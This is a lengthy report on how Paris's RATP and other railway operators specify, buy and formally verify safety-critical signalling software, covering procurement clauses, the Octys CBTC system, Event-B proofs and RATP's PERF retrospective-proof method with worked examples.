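RFI left most design choices to the supplier, as long as the supplier documented every step. It preferred the programming language Ada but accepted C, with strict coding rules and automatic checks, because many suppliers were reluctant to use Ada. At SIL 3 and 4, the designers and programmers had to work in a separate part of the organisation from the people who checked their work. RFI relaxed this rule for simple systems, partly to help small companies with few staff.

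The project ended with a trial that other buyers could copy cheaply. RFI's engineers modelled a level crossing in Statecharts, with instructors from the tool's vendor, and then did the same in SDL. They found Statecharts more natural to read and write, but SDL had better analysis tools. RFI also planned to buy a new system for spacing trains along the line as a pilot, to find out where the rules needed changing. Until such a purchase tested them, the rules remained a proposal, with no evidence that suppliers would accept them or that they would lead to safer software.

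### Listing properties and leaving the method open

An operator that lists the dangerous states a supplier must rule out has less need to rank methods. One supplier can develop its software in B and another can run a model checker on a finished program, as long as each method covers every state.

This wording also helps with a problem in procurement law. Under Article 60, a buyer that sets a functional requirement cannot reject a bid that complies with a European standard on the same subject, if the bidder shows that compliance meets the requirement. EN 50716 covers SIL 4 and lets suppliers reach it without proof, so an operator that asks only for SIL 4 software may have to accept a bid without proof. But the standard covers railway software development in general and has no rule about when a particular set of points may move. Complying with it is therefore not enough to meet a requirement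 to prove that the software follows such a rule.

The operator still has to decide how close to the software its properties should be. Dmitrieva gives examples from RATP's work, starting with the hazards of the railway itself: derailment, collision, and injury to staff when the system is running in a degraded mode. One way for a train to derail is for points to move as it arrives. RATP's simplest property against this forbade any command to the points while a train occupied the stretch of track before the signal. A more refined version reads, with the names translated:

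train_approaching = zone_occupied ∧ (signal_green ∨ timer_running)

train_approaching ⇒ ¬command_left ∧ ¬command_right

The simple version was presumably too strict, because a train may be waiting at a red signal while the interlocking moves the points for another train. An operator can write a property like this without knowing how the supplier will design the software. But Dmitrieva points out that the proof needs a rather complex model of the trains and equipment around the interlocking.

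Requirements for a single piece of equipment need a simpler model, or none. On line 13, one requirement defined which cab was the front of the train, based on which cab was active and whether the driving mode required reversing. While translating this requirement into mathematics, RATP's staff noticed that the specification initially set cab A as the front, but the code initially set cab B.

Requirements on individual software components, such as raising an alarm on receiving a speed outside the permitted range, are even easier to prove. But somebody then has to check separately that together they make the equipment safe. They are also of little use in a tender, because they depend on a design that the supplier may not have produced yet. The operator can instead put properties of the railway and the equipment into the tender, and require the supplier to connect them to its components later.

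The main risk of this approach is that the operator forgets a property. Deriving the properties from hazards, as RATP does, should leave fewer gaps than collecting rules from engineers' memories. The operator can also ask each bidder to propose additions, since suppliers know from other railways how their products can fail.

### Giving suppliers a formal specification

An infrastructure manager often buys from several companies whose equipment has to work together. Basile, ter Beek and colleagues argue in *Designing a Demonstrator of Formal Methods for Railways Infrastructure Managers* that the manager is responsible for writing a rigorous specification and should give the same one to every supplier. They wrote the paper while planning 4SECURail, a European research project that ran from November 2019 to November 2021.

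Their plan keeps the specification in ordinary language, so that it can serve as the legal document. It adds models that a supplier can run to check its understanding of the text, models for formal verification, and a set of tests. Keeping all of these consistent takes considerable work, because a correction to one may affect the rest. A contract also needs a rule for cases where the text and a model disagree. If the text is the legal document, it presumably prevails, even where the model is more precise.

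*The 4SECURail Formal Methods Demonstrator*, by Mazzanti and Belli, describes how the project tried this on part of an existing European standard. The standard covers radio block centres, which are the trackside computers that manage how far each train may travel, and the messages that two centres exchange when a train crosses from one area to the next. The team drew the requirements as diagrams of states and events, turned the diagrams into models that a computer could run, and analysed the models with formal tools. It worked through about 53 versions, gradually widening the set of requirements. Even the first drawings exposed duplications and ambiguities in the official text, which the team later rewrote.

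The exercise also showed how far such a specification is from a proved product. The team left out the layer that protects messages against corruption and forgery because it lacked the time and money. EULYNX, a railway standards initiative, had chosen the graphical notation SysML, but the team used only a very small part of it because SysML as a whole has no agreed rigorous meaning. The team found no suitable translation tool, so it translated the diagrams into the first formal model by hand. Mazzanti and Belli say that formal analysis of a standard can only be partial and has to concentrate on chosen scenarios, because a standard leaves many options open. The proof for Météor, by contrast, covered one particular program.

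EULYNX applies the idea of a common specification to real purchases by defining standard interfaces between an interlocking and the equipment it controls, such as points and signals. Its latest release, announced in *Baseline Set 4 Release 4 published* (2025), includes requirements that engineering tools can import, exported models, and simulators of trackside equipment. According to EULYNX's *Annual Report 2025*, the Spanish and Polish infrastructure managers and Indian Railways joined that year, and work began on the next set of specifications.

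Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, now has technical authority over part of this work, as its *Trackside assets specifications* explains. On 1 June 2026 its steering group adopted an approach for publishing conformance tests with the specifications, a decision listed in its *System Pillar governance*.

The specifications are still incomplete. *Cost of Non Standardisation* (May 2026), by the infrastructure managers' association EIM, calls on the sector to finish them faster. EIM's *ERTMS cost reduction* (2026) warns that every "black-box" signalling system bought without standard interfaces makes the buyer dependent on its vendor for years.

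Standard interfaces help only indirectly an operator that wants proof. They give signals, points and commands stable names, so the operator can reuse its safety properties with the next supplier. Conformance shows that equipment from two companies can exchange messages correctly. An interlocking could pass every conformance test and still send a correctly formatted command to move points under a train, so the operator needs its safety properties as well.

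### An illustration: redrafting a vague clause

A tender for an interlocking might say, "The software shall be demonstrated safe." This sentence does not define "safe" or "demonstrated", so a supplier could reasonably answer it with a test report and a certificate of compliance with the standard. The alternative wording below is an illustration, not taken from a real contract, and an operator would need its own engineers and lawyers to adapt it.

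1. Properties. The supplier shall prove that the delivered software, with the configuration data for the site, satisfies every property in Annex A in every state it can reach. Annex A includes:
   - P1: The interlocking never commands points to move while a train occupies the track section that contains them.
   - P2: The interlocking never commands points to move while a train is approaching the signal that protects them, if that signal shows "go" or its release timer is running.
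2. Assumptions. The proof may rely only on the assumptions in Annex B, for example that the detection equipment reports a section as occupied whenever a train is in it. The supplier may propose more. It may use them only after the operator has accepted them in writing and named a person responsible for making sure that they hold on the railway.
3. Method. The supplier may use the B method or any other method that covers every reachable state. Annex C contains two designs for a small interlocking, one of which violates P1 or P2. Each bidder shall find the violation, prove the other design correct and submit this work with its tender. The operator shall judge the work by the criteria in Annex C and give written reasons for any rejection.
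4. Evidence. With each version of the software, the supplier shall deliver the formal model, the properties and assumptions in the form that the proof tool reads, a record of the proof that a separate program can check, and evidence that the model matches the code.
5. Access. For as long as the system is in service, the supplier shall give the operator and its assessor the source code and configuration data, and shall allow them to analyse both with their own tools. They shall keep the material confidential.
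6. Failure. If any property is false or remains unproved, the operator may refuse the software and withhold the acceptance payment. The supplier shall correct the software at its own cost and repeat every proof that the change affects. If the cause is a mistake in Annex A or B, the operator shall pay. Only the operator's head of safety may waive a property, in writing and for a stated period.

Annexes A and B have to be compatible. Real detection equipment takes time to react, and if Annex B allowed a delay of one second, P1 might become impossible to prove, because the interlocking could command the points during that second, before the train was reported. The operator could rewrite P1 to refer to *reported* trains, but somebody would then have to show separately that the delay is harmless. It is much better to discover this while drafting than after the supplier has spent a year on the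 proof.

Clause 3 includes a trial because of the Milan judgment. The trial gives the operator something to assess before it awards the contract, and bidders who use B have to pass it too. Testing alone might find the violation in the faulty design, but it would not prove the other design correct.

Clause 5 requires less than the law allows. Article 60 allows a tender to specify whether the supplier must transfer its intellectual property rights. The operator only needs to read and analyse the code, and a supplier will probably charge less for that access than for giving up ownership.

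Clause 6 includes the words "remains unproved" because a proof tool can run out of time or memory without reaching an answer. If the contract covered only properties shown to be false, the supplier could insist on payment because nobody had found a fault. The operator pays for its own mistakes because bidders would otherwise raise their prices to cover a risk they cannot control.

Suppliers will probably resist clause 3 the most, because they would have to do unpaid proof work for a contract they may not win. The operator could pay each shortlisted bidder a fixed sum for the trial. It could also show suppliers the draft annexes some months before the tender. Those without proof experience would then have time to find a partner, and the operator would have a last chance to find errors in its properties.

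## What the buyer keeps in its own hands: experts, tools and interfaces

A contract can require a supplier to deliver a proof, but the operator still needs someone to judge whether the proof covers the right properties and rests on true assumptions. RATP could do this because it employed its own assessors, paid for a proof tool that suppliers could use, and controlled the specification that divides its train control system among the suppliers.

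### The software assessment laboratory

RATP created its software assessment laboratory, AQL, in 1990, a year after SACEM entered service. Dmitrieva, who worked there, gave its size in 2014 as 30 people, half of them engineers or PhDs and half technicians. The laboratory was part of an engineering department of 1,100 people in a company of 55,000.

AQL checks suppliers' safety cases, the documented arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Its work covers development from the requirements to the finished software. Where it thinks a supplier's method is weak, it does its own analysis. An operator that cannot do such analysis can confirm that a test report is complete and properly signed, but cannot easily find out what the tests missed.

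The laboratory has also been the independent safety assessor for Stockholm's public transport company and for the transport authority of a large American city that Dmitrieva does not name. This outside work probably helps keep the specialists in practice. Bonvoisin says RATP is confident of keeping its skills in formal methods partly because the work keeps coming. A city that replaces its signalling once every thirty years could not keep 30 such specialists busy, but it could hire another operator's laboratory, as Stockholm did.

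### Why RATP kept it when the law required an outside assessor

Bonvoisin dates France's present system of authorising urban railways to 2002. Its main decree followed on 9 May 2003. The rules require that the full safety argument be open to inspection and that an independent body assess it. The transport authority also had to send the prefect, the state's local representative, a safety file for every urban system already in service, according to a note from the Ministère du Développement durable.

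The French government's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* replaced the 2003 decree. It requires a new or modified system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one, or as comparable systems elsewhere. The transport authority or its representative chooses the assessor, who must be independent of the client, the engineer in charge, the builder and the operator. STRMTG, the state's technical service for guided transport, adds that the person who signs the assessment must have been independent of the system for the past five years. The prefect then approves or refuses the safety file, and a lack of reply counts as refusal.

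RATP kept AQL, its in-house laboratory, instead of relying on the outside assessor alone. In Bonvoisin's account, it decided that its experience with safety-critical systems obliged it "to make up its own mind". An in-house laboratory can also check for proof, which the outside assessor cannot insist on under the European standard.

AQL is not fully independent, because it belongs to RATP, which ordered the system and needs the line to open. AQL was also the independent assessor of the proof tool that RATP had commissioned. Accordingly, RATP is accredited as a type C inspection body under the international standard ISO 17020. Type A is for bodies independent of everyone involved, while type C is for those whose parent organisation designs, supplies or uses the things they inspect, provided that they have safeguards against conflicts of interest. Type C bodies may also take outside customers.

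Under French law, an operator cannot be the assessor required for the authorisation of its own line. RATP is not among the 13 approved bodies that STRMTG (2025) listed in May 2025, although a body can also qualify through accreditation.

The objection has less force when RATP is deciding whether to accept a delivery. At that point RATP mostly benefits from finding faults, because the supplier still has to correct them. This changes as the opening date approaches and each new fault threatens a delay. The outside assessor is most useful then, although it isn't fully independent, because the transport authority picks it. A circular from the Ministère du Développement durable calls the independent evaluation a "deuxième regard", or second look, which implies that somebody has already taken a first.

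The controller that ClearSy built for RATP's platform doors shows how the layers fit together. One of its tasks is to reopen the platform doors only after they have opened and closed once, the train has stopped in its normal position, and the train's doors have closed fully and started to reopen, in that order. According to ClearSy's *COPP Fiche Technique* (2020), the company used the B method and had a safety team separate from its developers. RATP and an independent body then verified the system.

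### A proof tool for suppliers that did not use B

After procurement law stopped RATP from insisting on B, some suppliers had no proof for the laboratory to judge. The problem was worst for interlockings. In 2001 RATP began replacing its relay interlockings with a computer-based type called PMI, which Thales supplied and whose logic was written as Petri nets. RATP first tried modelling the interlocking rules in B, but it found the language too unfamiliar to signalling engineers, and no supplier was using B to develop computer-based interlockings.

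RATP turned to model checking. A trial with Thales, the French research laboratory Verimag and the Swedish company Prover Technology showed that a tool could prove properties of software developed in the supplier's usual notation. At RATP's request, Prover Technology then built Prover Certifier, a toolkit designed to meet the requirements of SIL 4. In an announcement by Prover Technology, Pierre Chartier, then RATP's safety director, said RATP had worked with the company since 2004. He hoped that formal techniques would reduce costs while keeping quality as high as possible.

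Prover Certifier carries out retrospective proof by a form of induction. Let P be the safety property and let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the successive states of the system. The tool chooses a number k and proves two statements:

P is true in each of the first k states, s₀ to sₖ₋₁

P(sᵢ) ∧ P(sᵢ₊₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sᵢ₊ₖ₋₁) ⇒ P(sᵢ₊ₖ), for every possible run of states

Together they show that P is always true, however long the system runs.

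With Atelier B, engineers had to build extra provers afterwards to guard against mistakes in the tool. Prover Certifier has such protection built in. Two different translators convert the supplier's software into a simple modelling language, and the toolkit proves that the two translations behave identically, so a mistake in one translator should show up as a difference. The proof engine also records its proof steps in a log, which a separate program checks.

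RATP gave the toolkit to Ansaldo for the zone controller on line 3, and to Thales for the interlockings on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Bonvoisin dates these proofs to 2009–2013. *Safety demonstration for a rail signaling application in nominal and degraded modes* (Mota, Dmitrieva and colleagues, 2014) describes Thales and RATP's joint work on the PMI.

This removed much of the cost that puts suppliers off. Thales and Ansaldo did not have to find or qualify a prover, and their programmers did not have to learn B, because RATP required the proof to fit around each supplier's normal way of working. Someone still had to write the properties, model the trains and equipment around the software, and investigate every counterexample. RATP's accounts do not say what the toolkit cost or how much either supplier saved, so another operator cannot use them to judge whether the approach would save money overall.

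Lending a tool is also easier to defend under procurement law than requiring a method, provided that every bidder can use it on the same terms. But if the operator's tool misses a dangerous fault, liability may be disputed, because the supplier may reasonably argue that the operator chose the tool. Both companies used the proofs in their own safety cases, which suggests that they took responsibility for the results. A contract should make that responsibility explicit.

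### Dependence on a few specialist firms

Operators and suppliers buy their proof tools and expertise from the same small group of companies. Prover Technology is privately owned and lists RATP, Ansaldo and Thales among its customers. Alstom and Siemens develop their train protection software with Atelier B, which ClearSy maintains, according to the company's *Presentation generale* (2024). Bonvoisin names ClearSy, Prover, Systerel and Saferiver as partners of RATP.

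This makes it harder to find independent people. Systerel, for example, is also one of STRMTG's approved assessors. If one of its engineers has helped to prove a system, the five-year rule should stop that engineer from signing the outside assessment of it. If one of these firms failed or raised its prices steeply, that would also affect an operator and several of its suppliers at once.

Bonvoisin was not very worried about a shortage of formal-methods specialists. He wrote in a 2016 paper, under the heading "the end of the skill issue", that universities were now teaching formal methods and the tools had become easier to use. His slides for the same conference, though, list "requires rare skills" among the usual drawbacks. Both can be true if specialists have become easier to hire but are still scarce.

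RATP reduced its dependence by learning to run the proofs itself, which it has done since 2010 under the name PERF. An operator can protect itself further by asking, in the contract for the tool, for a full description of the modelling language, so that another company could build a tool that reads the same models, and for a third party to hold a copy of the source code in case the vendor closes. These measures help little unless the operator has people who can use the description and the code.

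### Octys: one train control system from several suppliers

RATP also wanted to avoid depending on one signalling supplier. In January 2004 its board approved a €95 million contract to modernise train control on lines 3, 5, 9, 10 and 12. The work went to Siemens, Ansaldo's French subsidiary CSEE and the engineering company Technicatome. RATP (2004) described its strategy as standardising products and diversifying suppliers.

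The resulting CBTC system, Octys, has four kinds of component: train controllers, which work out each train's position from beacons and wheel sensors; zone controllers beside the track; input/output modules, which connect the zone controllers to the interlocking; and a radio and data network.

RATP can buy each component from a different company because a common specification defines what each one must do and which messages it exchanges. The interlocking, which is the only system that moves the points, remains separate and is often much older.

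The scheme has worked commercially, though slowly. RATP expected line 3 to be ready in 2008, with lines 5, 12, 9 and 10 following about every 18 months, but the first Octys deployment came in 2010. Line 12, due around 2011, is still not ready. Railway Gazette reports that Hitachi Rail has a firm order of 20 million euros for that line's trackside equipment, with options that could bring it to 65 million, and that Siemens is to equip the trains by 2028. Rail Technology Magazine's *Hitachi Rail to upgrade Paris Metro line 12 with its digital signalling* adds that Hitachi's design follows RATP's technical specifications.

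On 12 March 2026 Alstom (2026) announced that RATP had chosen it for line 8. The contract, part of the current OCTYS 2030 programme, covers the on-board equipment, the radio system and overall coordination of the automatic driving system. The trains will still have drivers, and new trains are due on the line by 2029. Alstom's on-board equipment was already running in more than 200 trains on lines 5, 6, 9, 10 and 11. In April 2026 RATP advertised a process for approving products, the *Processus de qualification du produit OCTYS 2030* (2026).

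Lines 6 and 12 will therefore both have Hitachi equipment on the track, with Alstom equipment on line 6's trains and Siemens equipment on line 12's. An earlier contract with Alstom, mainly for lines 10, 7bis and 3bis, gives RATP the option of putting Alstom equipment on 47 trains on line 3, where the trackside equipment is Hitachi's.

But a common specification cannot guarantee a wide choice of suppliers. Alstom now has the on-board work on most Octys lines. Hitachi has bought the signalling businesses of both Ansaldo and Thales, the two companies to which RATP gave Prover Certifier. RATP can still replace one part of a line's system without replacing the rest, which gives it some bargaining power even with two or three bidders.

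### The reasons that suppliers kept secret

When several companies supply parts of a system, every component may meet its specification and the whole may still be unsafe, because the specifications leave something out. No single supplier can solve this problem. Déharbe, Molinero Perez and Sabatier (2017), in *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System*, note that responsibility for such a failure would probably fall on RATP, which puts the system together.

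Engineers from RATP and the suppliers wrote the Octys specification in a joint working group. It included safety constraints on the whole system, some of which the group accepted on expert judgment alone. Bonvoisin explains that no document justified these constraints, because the suppliers were keeping industrial secrets from one another. RATP worried that a company new to Octys might misread a constraint whose purpose nobody had written down.

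In April 2016 RATP therefore started a project to prove from the specifications that the design was safe. ClearSy did the proof, as it had for a New York subway line, and Siemens advised because it knew Octys well. ClearSy's team grew from three to five engineers, some of them part-time. The project was due to end in late 2017, so the planned effort was under nine person-years, not counting the experts at RATP and Siemens.

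The team used **Event-B**, a relative of the B method for whole systems, which does not aim to produce code. As in B, the engineer states properties that must always be true, but events take the place of a program's operations. An event can be a calculation by a supplier's computer, but also a train rolling forward or a piece of equipment failing. Each event has a guard, the condition under which it can happen. For each one, the engineer has to prove:

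I(s) ∧ G(s) ⇒ I(s′)

Here, I stands for the required properties, G for the guard, s for the state before the event and s′ for any state the event can lead to. If the properties are true at the start and every event preserves them, they stay true whatever order the events come in.

The Octys proof centres on a protection zone around each train, the stretch of track within which the train's own brakes will keep it as long as nothing else on the track changes. If every zone is free of conflicting trains and unlocked points, the railway is safe. The team knew little about the design of the old interlockings, so it assumed only that they had been safe before Octys was installed. It then had to show that each function of Octys left the protection zones safe.

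### How the proof produces a requirement

One of these functions is a backup for track circuits, which detect electrically whether a train is on a section of track. A broken track circuit reports its section as occupied, which is safe but holds up traffic. With the backup switched on, the zone controller also works out from train positions whether the section is empty, and the interlocking treats the section as free if either source reports it free.

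The drawback is delay. When a train enters an empty section, the interlocking registers the section as occupied only after both the track circuit and the zone controller report the change. A track circuit takes about 0.2 seconds, but the zone controller has to wait for messages and do its calculations. If the controller takes too long, the train could leave one section before the interlocking registers it in the next. The interlocking would then briefly register the train in neither section, and could release points that the train has not yet crossed.

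Take two neighbouring sections, A and then B. The interlocking must see B as occupied no later than it sees A as free:

B seen occupied ≤ A seen free

Two assumptions put limits on these times. After the rear of the train leaves A, at least T_min passes before the interlocking sees A as free. After the front enters B, at most T_max passes before the interlocking sees B as occupied. The condition is therefore certain to hold if

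(front enters B) + T_max ≤ (rear leaves A) + T_min

or, rearranged,

T_max − T_min ≤ (rear leaves A) − (front enters B)

Since the sections touch, the right-hand side is the time the train takes to pass over the boundary between them. That time is shortest for the shortest train at the highest speed, which gives the final requirement:

T_max − T_min ≤ minimum train length ÷ maximum speed

The same argument applies at each boundary, so it covers the whole line. To use invented figures, a 75-metre train at 20 metres per second allows 3.75 seconds, while a 45-metre train at the same speed allows only 2.25. An operator that bought shorter trains could therefore make the system unsafe without changing the software. The full proof also accounts for gaps between track circuits and for the parts at each end of a train that do not trigger them.

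Déharbe and colleagues found that Octys already met this requirement, but the documents they had received contained neither the requirement nor the reasoning behind it. Although the designers had chosen suitable values, a new supplier or a later engineer could not have known which changes were dangerous.

In the second published example, a signal turns red either because a train has passed it and entered its route or because someone has cancelled the route in an emergency. The zone controller cannot always distinguish the two cases, because the train positions it receives are slightly out of date. Braking the train every time would disrupt normal service, but never braking could let a train run onto a cancelled route after the interlocking had released the points.

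The solution is for the zone controller to wait a limited time before sending the brake command. The interlocking keeps a cancelled route locked for a fixed time, L. If the train needs at most S to receive the command and stop, the controller can wait at most L − S, less any delay in receiving the signal's red status. Suppliers want this limit stated exactly, because a longer wait means fewer needless stops.

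Between them, the two examples require something of every part of the system.

| Part | What the safety argument needs from it |
|---|---|
| Interlocking | It was safe before Octys, and it keeps a cancelled route locked for the stated time |
| Track circuits | No section reports itself free while a train is on it |
| Zone controller | It reports an occupied section in time, and orders braking before the deadline |
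| Input/output modules and radio | They pass on information within known times |
| Train controller | It reports its position with a known margin of error, obeys the speed limit and stops the train within a known time |
| RATP | It runs no train shorter than the minimum length in the calculation |

The team had to justify every assumption. Most were already requirements in the Octys documents, though some needed clearer wording. If an assumption was implicit, an expert had to confirm it. If it described another Octys function, the team proved it separately. For each assumption, the engineers described an accident that could happen if it were false and checked that the proof failed without the assumption.

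A proof like this can still miss a feature elsewhere in the specification that bypasses the mechanism the proof covers. The team read every section of the dozen or so documents to check that nothing contradicted the model, and found no other remedy. The team also looked for requirements that the documents marked as safety-critical but the proof never used. Each of these requirements was either unnecessary or a sign that the team had overlooked something, and only people who knew the history of the design could tell which.

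### What RATP gained from the proof

CLEARSY (2021) reported that the work, by then applied to lines 3 and 5, had filled some gaps in the specification and produced a clear argument for the safety of Octys. Neither that report nor the 2017 paper mentions a dangerous fault in the design. For each property, CLEARSY wrote a document that an engineer can follow without knowing Event-B. The main benefit was probably these written reasons, which RATP can give to any future supplier without revealing a competitor's secrets.

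The system-level proof assumes that every component meets its specification. In 2017 the team expected RATP to use these assumptions as the properties to prove about each supplier's code, but RATP had not yet done so. Until someone proves them, the software can contain an error even if the system-level proof is correct.

Déharbe and colleagues also think the proof came too late. They would bring in a separate proof team once a design exists but before it is final, while awkward requirements are still easy to change. An operator that writes its own interface specification could do this before the first tender. It could also require suppliers in the working group to justify the constraints they propose, if necessary to the operator alone under a confidentiality agreement.

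### Going back to relays

Octys let RATP mix suppliers for train control, but the PMI interlocking tied it to Thales, because the application software was proprietary. The interlocking also ran on ordinary commercial computers, which RATP did not expect to last more than 20 years. Because RATP could not replace all its relay interlockings at once, it still had to keep its relay specialists. By the end of the first contract, it no longer thought the PMI was such a good choice.

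None of these complaints was about safety. Thales and RATP had proved the PMI's safety properties, but the proofs didn't extend the life of the computers or let another company maintain the software. During a purchase, an operator can easily concentrate on proof and neglect the terms that will matter fifteen years later.

RATP had started buying computer-based interlockings partly because it feared that manufacturers would stop making its old safety relay, the NS1. It has since developed a replacement, CRIS, from standard electronic parts. The new relay is cheaper, and several manufacturers could make it. RATP built a new interlocking, PHPI, around it. PHPI is quick to install, its relays can be monitored remotely, and it can be tested in the factory on benches that simulate the railway.

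RATP planned to keep formal proof in the new design. A relay circuit is a physical arrangement of true-or-false conditions, so a model checker can analyse it much as it analyses software. RATP began adapting its proof tools to read the circuit drawings directly. The first PHPI was due to enter service at the end of 2016 with conventional checks, and the first with a full proof was due by 2019. RATP had done more than any other operator to promote proved software, but it planned to renew its interlockings with relays, whose drawings its own signalling engineers could read.

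## Accepting or rejecting delivered software

RATP's laboratory, AQL, assesses each safety-critical system before it goes into service. Since 2010 it has done part of this work with PERF (Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model), RATP's own form of retrospective proof. According to *B-PERFect*, a paper on extending PERF, RATP uses the method "whenever possible". Otherwise its engineers review the documents, code and tests by hand. *HLL Tutorial by RATP* (Blanc and Ordioni, 2019) describes an assessment that starts after the supplier's own validation and continues until the line opens.

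### Two programs that move points

A small invented example shows what the laboratory is looking for. An interlocking computer repeats one cycle endlessly: it reads its inputs, calculates, and sends its outputs. Suppose the operator requires that the computer never command points to move while the track section containing them is occupied:

always ¬(command ∧ occupied_now)

Program A sends the command if someone has requested it and the section is free in the present cycle. Program B has a slip in it, and uses the section's state from the cycle before:

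A: command = request ∧ free_now

B: command = request ∧ free_before

With two possible states for the section before, two for the section now, and a request or none, there are eight cases.

| Section before | Section now | Request | A commands | B commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | No | No | No |
| Free | Free | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free | Occupied | No | No | No |
| **Free** | **Occupied** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes: property broken** |
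| Occupied | Free | No | No | No |
| Occupied | Free | Yes | Yes | No |
| Occupied | Occupied | No | No | No |
| Occupied | Occupied | Yes | No | No |

A tester might try a request with the track empty, a request with a train standing on the section, and an empty track with no request. Program B gives the right answer in all three cases. These tests run every line of the program and show that each of its two conditions can change the result by itself, so a coverage report would look complete. The fault appears only if a train arrives during a cycle when a request is present.

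A tester could try every case if there were only eight, but nobody can list every combination of values for 75,000 variables. *Software Model Checking of Interlocking Programs*, by James, Moller and Roggenbach, describes work with the supplier Siemens Mobility on interlockings of up to this size.

### From the supplier's code to a checked proof

PERF first translates the supplier's code, or the model from which the supplier generates code, into a modelling language called HLL. An HLL variable is a sequence of values, one for each cycle. HLL has no order of execution, so the translation can look quite unlike the original. *Validation of Formal Models Transformation through Animation* (Halchin, Singh and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a function that calculates a train's position. The train starts 10 units along segment 1, each segment is 30 units long, and the train travels another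 30 units. The original code adds the distances to get 40, subtracts one segment length, and puts the train 10 units along segment 2. For a longer journey, it would repeat the subtraction in a loop. In the HLL version, each pass through the loop becomes a new group of equations with its own variables.

By 2019 RATP had translators for SCADE and for restricted forms of C and Ada. Blanc and Ordioni warned that the C and Ada translators suited automatically generated code and were not easy to use on handwritten code. This limit matters because the on-board software for each of metro lines 5 and 9 contained about 175,000 lines of handwritten C.

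Next, an engineer writes the safety properties in HLL, along with a model of the software's surroundings that contains the environment assumptions. The points example needs almost no such model, because its property involves only the program's own inputs and outputs. Properties about real trains need a much larger model. In a research project on the part of a zone controller that tracks trains, Blanc and Ordioni needed 2,805 lines to model the software and another 2,585, nearly half the total, to describe the possible track layouts and how trains move.

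The toolkit then expands everything into formulas about single bits. It checks for basic errors, such as a calculation that overflows or a reference to a place outside a table, and passes the formulas to the proof engine. At the core of the engine is a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. The toolkit asks it for a violation. For Program B, the solver has to satisfy both of these lines:

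command = request ∧ free_before

command ∧ occupied_now

It can do so by making all four variables true, as in the fourth row of the table. For Program A, the first line contains free_now instead. The section cannot be free and occupied in the same cycle, so no values work and the property is proved.

Each property ends up proved, falsified or undecided. If the engine falsifies a property, it returns a counterexample, and an engineer has to find the cause. The software may be dangerous, the model of its surroundings may allow something that can't happen on a railway, or the engineer may have written the property badly. In the train-tracking project, where the specification had been translated into HLL by hand, the failed proofs exposed mistranslations and typing errors. James and colleagues found that engineers learned little from seeing only the final, dangerous state. They needed the whole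 sequence of events that led to it, though it was laborious to read.

The two kinds of answer need different checks. An engineer can confirm a counterexample by replaying it on the original software. "Proved" means that the engine found no violation, but a faulty engine might have stopped searching too soon. The separate check of the proof log guards against this. Checking a proof is much simpler than finding one, so the checker can be a small program that people can inspect.

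A perfect argument is still worthless if it concerns the wrong program. Suppose the translator confused a variable's present value with its previous one. It could turn Program B into Program A, and the engine would correctly prove that a program nobody had delivered was safe. PERF therefore uses the same double translation as Prover Certifier. Both versions receive the same inputs, and the engine has to prove that their outputs always agree:

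always (command₁ = command₂)

If one translator had made this mistake, the comparison would fail on the two rows of the table where A and B give different answers. The expansion into bits also uses two separate programs. A mistake that both translators share would still go undetected, for example if their programmers had misread the same sentence in the language manual.

RATP has also been extending PERF to software written in B, which accounts for half of its embedded software, according to Halchin and colleagues. The B proof shows that the code follows its formal specification, but people check the specification itself against the system's needs by reading it. With PERF, the laboratory could prove directly that the supplier's B code meets the laboratory's own safety requirements. Halchin and colleagues set out to prove that the rules for translating B code for PERF were correct, and their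 failed attempts exposed inconsistencies. In 2019 they were still turning the prototype translator into an industrial tool.

### Induction, and states that never occur

Programs A and B store information for at most one cycle. Other functions depend on much earlier events, and a railway runs for years, so the engine cannot examine every possible history. Instead, it uses induction, as in the Octys proof. It tries to show that the safety property is true at the start and that no cycle can lead from a state where it is true to one where it is false.

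Blanc and Ordioni explain this with a counter that starts at 0, adds 1 every cycle, and goes back to 0 after reaching 10. The program stores it in four bits, which could hold any number up to 15. To prove that the counter never exceeds 10, the engine assumes that it is at most 10 now and checks its next value. If the counter is at 10, it goes back to 0, and if it is lower, adding 1 cannot take it past 10, so the proof succeeds.

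Now suppose that the value 13 would release locked points, and that the operator asks only for proof that the counter is never 13. This property is true, but it is too weak to prove by induction. The induction step must hold for every value that satisfies the property, including 12, and the value after 12 is 13. The real counter never reaches 12, but the induction step does not take that into account.

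One way round this is k-induction, the technique in RATP's toolkit, which looks back over k successive states instead of one. With k = 2, the engine can still start from 11 and go through 12 to 13. With k = 3, it would need a value that leads to 11, and there is none, because 10 leads back to 0. The engine completes the proof by checking the first three values, 0, 1 and 2.

Alternatively, an engineer can add an invariant, another property that is always true. Here "the counter is at most 10" would do. The engine proves it by ordinary induction and then uses it to rule out 12. Sometimes an invariant is the only way. If the counter could pause, a hypothetical run could stay at 12 for any number of cycles before moving to 13, so no value of k would be large enough. The invariant would still work. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) identifies the general weakness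 of k-induction as its inability, by itself, to distinguish the states a program can reach from those it can't. *Interpolating Strong Induction* (2019) explains that ordinary induction can prove anything k-induction can, given a stronger property. Using k-induction saves the trouble of finding that property.

When a property is undecided, the buyer has neither a proof nor a fault to show the supplier. This can happen often. The tool that James and colleagues built for Siemens could check an interlocking against about 350 safety principles in two hours, but it left 35–40% of the properties undecided. Induction failed on them, and a search through a limited number of cycles found no counterexample. A later student project used a different algorithm, IC3, which finds useful invariants automatically. It settled all of them in less than a second each. A buyer may therefore learn little about the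 software from a large number of undecided properties, because the cause may be a weakness in the tool.

The buyer should not count an undecided property as a pass. It can ask the supplier's designers for invariants, since they know which variables always change together, or it can try another proof engine. It should also check that every added invariant has been proved, because an unproved one is another assumption.

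### What RATP says PERF has found and saved

RATP has accepted software on the basis of retrospective proof in two ways. With Thales's interlockings and Ansaldo's zone controller, the proof was part of the supplier's safety case, and RATP had to judge it. CLEARSY's *Formal verification of RATP interlocking systems* describes how the company helped RATP check Thales's proof for line 1 and prove some of the properties itself. For the on-board controller on line 5 and the CBTC system on line 13, which Bonvoisin dates to 2013 and 2014, RATP ran the proof for its own assessment, independently of the supplier's validation.

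The first interlocking proof took longer than RATP hoped. In 2007 Chartier had 17 safety properties, derived from the hazards of collision and derailment, and expected a complete proof of a real site within a few months. But the earliest proof on Bonvoisin's list dates from 2009.

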